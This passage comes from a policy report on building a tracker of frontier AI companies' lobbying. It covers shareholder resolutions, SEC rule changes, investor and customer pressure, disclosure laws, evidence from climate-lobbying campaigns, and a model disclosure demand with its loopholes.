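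Better search software would save a modest share of the hours. The transparency index's tool did help with searching, finding more than the human team on an average of 13 indicators per company and less on eight. But searches make up only 228 of the 876 hours, so halving them would save 13% of the subtotal. People would still have to read the letters and answer the companies.

The host also can't fill 0.8 of a post with one person, because double coding takes three. The work will be heavier in some months than others. In 2026 the Illinois audit fight ran from mid-May to early July, and California's legislature finishes its bills around the end of August. Two part-time coders who can work full time in those months, with an editor to handle replies and disputes, would suit the tracker better than one researcher working steadily all year.

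## Getting the standard adopted and what similar demands have achieved

A tracker can launch without any developer's consent, but only the developers can fill in the disclosure form. They might do so voluntarily, or because shareholders pass resolutions asking for it, investors or customers make it a condition of a deal, or a legislature requires it. Which of these can work depends largely on who controls the company.

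Anthropic went public on Nasdaq in November 2026, in what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called a record share sale. OpenAI is still private. Greg Brockman expects it to be ready for a listing in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) puts the likely date in the first half of that year.

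| Company | Listed? | Who has the last word | Who else has leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Yes | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with slightly over half the votes | Investment funds; large customers |
| Meta | Yes | Mark Zuckerberg, with roughly 60% of the votes | Investment funds; advertisers |
| Microsoft | Yes | No single shareholder | Investment funds; business and government customers |
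| Anthropic | Since 19 November 2026 | Its seven co-founders, with 50.1% of the votes | The Long-Term Benefit Trust; Amazon and Google as shareholders |
| OpenAI | No | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board | Microsoft and other investors; business customers |

The votes of Anthropic's co-founders come from a single special share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Another special share lets the trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its public mission, elect four of the seven directors. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote either share. Someone who wants Anthropic to disclose its lobbying should write to the trustees as well as the chief executive, because the trustees choose most of the board that would oversee the disclosure.

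### Asking companies to volunteer

Voluntary publication is the quickest route, because an executive can approve it without a vote or a new law. Anthropic has a good reason to go first, because it says it supports preemption only with a strong federal standard, and publishing every version of its draft bill would let readers check this. OpenAI now says it never supported the liability shield in SB 3444, and it could publish its April 2026 testimony for the bill so that readers can check that claim.

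Employees probably have more influence here than outsiders do. More than 1,200 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", and a developer can't easily replace its senior researchers. They could ask for the disclosure form by signing a similar document.

A company can also stop volunteering information, as xAI did with the Future of Life Institute's survey. If a company stopped disclosing its lobbying in the middle of a legislative session, readers could miss the request they most need to see.

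### Resolutions at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft

A shareholder resolution is a request to the company that shareholders vote on at its annual meeting. Most are advisory, so a board can ignore one that passes, though it then has to explain its decision to the shareholders who elect it.

Shareholders have asked Alphabet to disclose more about its indirect lobbying, in a resolution listed in a database run by the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network. The resolution's supporters pointed out that Alphabet ranks highly on the CPA-Zicklin Index but that the index doesn't cover lobbying, according to PRI's *Lobbying report at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. TechGraph's *Alphabet shareholders reject all 13 proposals, re-elect entire board* reports that a narrower 2025 resolution on lobbying and child safety got 655 million votes for and 11.8 billion against, which is about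 5.3% support.

In 2026, Alphabet's and Meta's shareholders each voted on ten proposals, none of them about lobbying. Meta's ranged from hate speech to executive pay, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* (2026). Lobbying is also absent from the six proposals put to Microsoft's shareholders in 2025, listed in Boardroom Alpha's *Microsoft Corp* (2025), and from the four for the meeting on 8 December 2026, listed in *Microsoft Aktie* (2026).

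| Meeting | Lobbying resolution | Another vote, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | Child-safety lobbying: 5.3% | Oversight of AI data use: about 12% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | None | One vote per share: 31% |
| Meta, 2026 | None | One vote per share: about 26% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | None | Report on human rights checks: over 26% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | None | Human rights proposal again, on 8 December |

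There is no recent vote on whether these companies should disclose their lobbying on frontier AI. The low vote on child safety is poor evidence of how such a vote would go, because investors may have disliked that resolution's wording or thought Alphabet's existing reports sufficient. The Microsoft figure, from Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), is more encouraging because it shows that a request for a report can get more than a quarter of the votes at a large AI company even when the board opposes it.

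### What dual-class shares do to a vote

Alphabet and Meta have dual-class shares: some, mostly the founders', carry ten votes and others carry one. Alphabet also has shares with no vote. This makes the published percentages a misleading measure of support among other shareholders. If Page and Brin cast half the votes at Alphabet and opposed the child-safety resolution, its 5.3% support amounts to about 10.5% of the other votes. By the same calculation, some 62% of outside votes at Alphabet supported one vote per share in 2026, but the proposal still lost by a wide margin.

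The founders' votes also help to decide whether a proposal can return. Under the federal rule, a company can leave out a proposal on a subject that recently failed to get 5% of the votes cast if shareholders have voted on it once, 15% if twice and 25% if three or more times, as the consultancy Meridian (2025) explains. To find the support a proposal needs from everyone else, divide the threshold by the share of votes that the controlling shareholders don't hold:

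| Controlling votes, all cast against | First vote: 5% | Second vote: 15% | Later votes: 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: none | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Alphabet: about 50% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Anthropic: 50.1% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Meta: about 60% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% |

The table assumes every shareholder votes. At Meta, a lobbying resolution would eventually need almost two-thirds of the outside votes to stay on the ballot. A proposal described in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* would have Meta publish voting results for each share class from 2027, so nobody would have to estimate the outside vote.

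Support from outside shareholders could embarrass the board at Alphabet or Meta but can't force it to act, so a campaign at either company should use a resolution to get a public answer. A campaign has a better chance of winning a vote at Microsoft.

### The rules for the 2026 season and after

Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US stock markets, requires a company to include an eligible shareholder's proposal in its voting papers unless one of a list of exceptions applies. A company that wanted to exclude a proposal used to ask SEC staff for their view, and both sides normally accepted it.

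In November 2025 the SEC staff stopped judging nearly all company requests to exclude shareholder proposals. For the 2026 season, if a company stated that it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal, the staff would reply that they didn't object, without checking that basis (Arnold & Porter, 2026). In August 2026 the staff stopped sending those replies too. Companies still have to notify the SEC and the shareholder when they exclude a proposal.

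Shareholders submitted 627 proposals in the 2026 season, 19% fewer than in 2025, and voted on 398 of them, according to A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026). Proposals on social subjects fell by about a third, from 209 to 141, while those on corporate governance rose by about a fifth. A&O Shearman suggests that shareholders moved to governance because companies were less likely to exclude it. Shareholders who file a lobbying resolution at a developer should therefore ask the board to check whether the company's lobbying matches its public commitments, which is a governance question, and leave out the merits of AI laws.

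*Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that average support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9%. The average could have risen just because governance proposals, which are popular with shareholders, made up more of the total, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that investors became more sympathetic.

If a company excludes a proposal unfairly, the shareholder can sue. Investors brought six of these cases in 2026. Three settled, two ended largely in the companies' favor and one ended in the shareholder's. In one settlement, New York pension funds sued AT&T, which soon agreed to include their proposal on workforce diversity. A small religious order or charity might not have the money to sue. It could instead urge investors to vote against the directors responsible, a risk that Mondaq's *The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience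 And Takeaways For The 2027 Season* (2026) warns companies about.

The shareholder-proposal route may soon close. On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would leave shareholder proposals to state law and each company's own rules. State law can be much stricter. According to Ballotpedia, Texas allows some companies to require shareholders to hold $1 million in shares before they can submit a proposal, while the SEC's lowest threshold is $2,000. A&O Shearman expects the existing rule to remain in force through the 2027 proxy season.

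Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 whatever the SEC does, according to Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*. But *Shareholder Setback* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025) reports that Microsoft left out a proposal from the investor John Chevedden in 2025 after the SEC failed to answer the company's request. Microsoft is still the obvious company for a first resolution because it has made this promise and has no controlling shareholder. Proposals are usually due 120 days before the anniversary of the last voting papers, which for Microsoft means about June 2027.

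Nobody who first bought Anthropic shares at the listing can file a shareholder proposal before 19 November 2027, because even those with $25,000 in shares must hold them for a year. The $2,000 threshold applies only to people who have held shares for three years. Earlier investors may qualify sooner.

Many resolutions succeed without a vote because the shareholder withdraws the proposal in return for a promise from the company. The SEC now cites this as a reason to rescind Rule 14a-8, arguing that frequent withdrawals show shareholders using proposals as bargaining tools, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026). Such a bargain is often the best available result for a disclosure standard. But the 229 proposals that never reached a vote in 2026 were not all successes, since that number includes proposals that companies excluded.

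Large investors also rely on two advisory firms, Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, when deciding how to vote. The Federal Trade Commission opened an antitrust investigation into both in November 2025, focusing on their environmental and social recommendations (A&O Shearman, *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege*, 2026). The firms may become more reluctant to support a resolution that looks political.

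### Conditions in investments and contracts

Private companies don't hold public votes, but they need investors' money. OpenAI has cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors were less interested than it had hoped. Investors have some bargaining power to ask for a lobbying disclosure before they sign, but much less afterwards.

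These investors may not want to ask. A fund that expects strict rules to reduce OpenAI's value may prefer that OpenAI lobby effectively and quietly. Microsoft, a major shareholder, also lobbies on AI. The same problem arises at Anthropic, where Amazon and Google each held shares worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Google would be asking Anthropic to disclose its positions on bills when Google doesn't publish its own.

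Pension funds and university endowments are more promising, because they own shares across the whole economy and would bear part of the cost of an AI disaster. They could ask OpenAI to complete the form before it goes public, and ask the banks selling its shares to describe the company's lobbying in the prospectus.

Customers can press for disclosure without owning shares. According to Brockman, businesses provide most of OpenAI's revenue. A hospital group or a bank could add a question to its purchasing form asking whether the supplier has published its position on every major frontier AI bill. One customer is unlikely to matter, but a group of large ones could agree to ask the same question. A city or state agency should ask only whether the company has disclosed its positions, because rewarding particular positions would invite a First Amendment lawsuit.

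### Putting disclosure into law

A law is the only route that covers both publicly traded and private developers, and the only one that can compel a company such as xAI to answer. Congress could add two lines to the federal lobbying report, one for the company's position on each bill and one for the changes it requested. California, New York or Illinois could do the same in their own registers. Colorado, Iowa and Massachusetts already require disclosure of positions on bills.

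The Supreme Court upheld a lobbying disclosure law in *United States v. Harriss* in 1954, though it read the law narrowly. A requirement to report facts, such as a bill number and a payment, is therefore more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than a requirement to explain why a company's lobbying contradicts its safety statements. Companies could argue that having to explain the contradiction forces them to criticise themselves. Legislators could require only the facts and leave the tracker to compare companies' lobbying with their safety statements.

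Companies would lobby against a lobbying disclosure law, and trade associations in every other industry would join them. A rule limited to frontier developers would have fewer opponents, but it would look like punishment for a handful of firms. The demand for voluntary disclosure shouldn't wait for legislation.

### Evidence that companies disclose more

Climate campaigners have tried most of these methods and have obtained more reports. Resolutions asking for reports on climate lobbying won a majority of shareholder votes at Chevron in 2020 and ExxonMobil in 2021. By 2022 more than 60 companies had published such reports, though few had paid for an outside audit. InfluenceMap later rated the reporting of companies targeted by Climate Action 100+ as poor.

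Neither the count nor the marks can show that investors caused the companies to publish their reports. A researcher would need to compare these companies with similar ones that investors hadn't approached. The sequence of events at Chevron and ExxonMobil makes some investor influence likely there, but it doesn't show how many of the other companies would have published anyway.

Companies have also become more open about their election spending, as measured by the CPA-Zicklin Index. The average score for S&P 500 companies rose from about 40% in 2015 to more than 50% by the early 2020s. The cause is unclear because the index covers nearly every large American company, leaving no unscored group for comparison, and other pressures on companies changed over the same years.

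The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the closest example in AI, and its history is less encouraging:

| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 | How the team gathered information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Searched public sources itself |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Asked companies to report on their own models |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Used companies' reports and wrote the rest itself |

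The first two editions used the same 100 indicators, so the rise of 21 points isn't the result of easier questions. Much of the rise came from asking companies for information they hadn't previously made public, which they supplied for an average of about 17 indicators each. This is fairly good evidence that direct requests produce disclosure, although the list of companies also changed, and those that agreed to take part may have been the most willing to disclose.

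The new indicators make the decline in 2025 hard to interpret, but some companies did publish less than before. A campaign that obtains a lobbying report should therefore ask the company to commit to reporting for several years, and check each year that the report still includes every field.

### Evidence that companies lobby differently

None of these figures shows whether lobbying changed. LobbyMap measures lobbying directly, but a rise in its average score wouldn't show that publishing the scores had worked. An electricity company that has built wind farms has a commercial reason to support climate policy, and would probably support it even if nobody scored the company. A company may also look more supportive because governments' proposals have become milder. And since the scores draw on several years of evidence, a company's rating can improve just because an old letter counts for less.

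Better evidence exists for ratings of other conduct. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) compared companies' toxic emissions before and after an agency began rating the environmental records of many more companies. Those with poor ratings improved more than the others did. Because the agency didn't expand its ratings in response to any one company's behavior, the study can support a causal claim much better than a rising average can. But it concerns emissions, which a factory can often cut cheaply, while a developer that stops opposing an audit clause may have to undergo audits for years.

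The clearest cases of changed behaviour are companies leaving trade associations. In 2014, Microsoft and Google left the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state legislators, after campaigners criticised its work against climate policy. Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said publicly that climate was the reason, so the criticism probably mattered to Google. But the council carried on, as American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers did after Shell and BP left.

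A company can also achieve something, within limits, by staying in a trade association. In 2021 the American Petroleum Institute (API), where Shell had stayed to press for changes, endorsed putting a price on carbon, but it then opposed a charge on methane emissions that Congress was considering. Other members had also pressed for change, and Democrats had just taken control of Congress and the White House, so nobody can say how much Shell contributed to the endorsement.

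Five frontier developers are too few for a statistical study to settle whether an AI tracker works. The tracker should still set up a fair test by recording each company's requests on audit clauses for a full session before making any demand, then comparing them with later requests on similar clauses. If OpenAI changed its position in the month after a demand and said why, that would be reasonable evidence of influence. If all five companies changed together, a major accident or a new federal bill would be a more likely explanation.

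### A model demand and how a company could evade it

A campaign demand has to be short enough for a chief executive to read and exact enough for an outsider to check. This one uses a few fields of the disclosure form:

> By 1 March 2027, publish one public page covering Illinois SB 315, Illinois SB 3444 and the federal FRONTIER Act. For each bill, list (1) your position on each version, with the date you gave it to an official, or "no position, no contact"; (2) every letter you sent and every amendment you proposed in writing; (3) every group you paid $10,000 or more in 2026 that lobbied on the bill, with the amount and any board seat; and (4) every conflict between such a group's position and yours, and what you did about it. Name the executive who approved the page, and keep it public for at least five years. You have complied if all four fields are complete for all three bills on the deadline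 and you correct any omission within 14 days of being shown evidence of it. You may withhold a proposed amendment to a pending bill for up to six months if the page says so.

The date falls before most spring committee hearings, so readers would have the record in time for the next round of bills. The test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the bills, so two people with the same evidence should usually reach the same answer.

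A developer could nevertheless pass without changing anything. Imagine one that supported SB 315 in public but wanted weaker audits:

| Field | What it publishes | What it carries on doing |
|---|---|---|
| Position | "SB 315: support" | Asks legislators for weaker audits in meetings |
| Letters | Its one supportive letter | Makes every difficult request by telephone |
| Payments | $400,000 to Association A | Pays the same dues next year |
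| Conflicts | "We told Association A that we disagreed about audits" | Lets the association ask for a veto |

Every entry is true. The company has also met the test, because the demand covers written amendments but not spoken requests, and the company only has to report what it did about a conflict, even if it did nothing useful.

Changing "in writing" to "in writing or in person" would close the first gap, but it would be hard to enforce because the tracker would need a legislator or an aide to report the conversation. The second gap needs a separate demand that developers respond within seven days of learning that an association has opposed a provision they support. In that time, they would have to write to the same officials, say that they disagree, and publish the letter.

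The second demand is more valuable than the first, and companies will resist it more. A developer could partly evade it by sending a polite letter that mentions its disagreement in the last paragraph, then letting the association's lobbyists keep arguing against its stated position. Legislators could still use the letter, however, because the association could no longer claim to speak for that company on audits.

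The campaign should announce the results of the two demands separately, so that a company that only publishes its records doesn't get credit for changing its lobbying.
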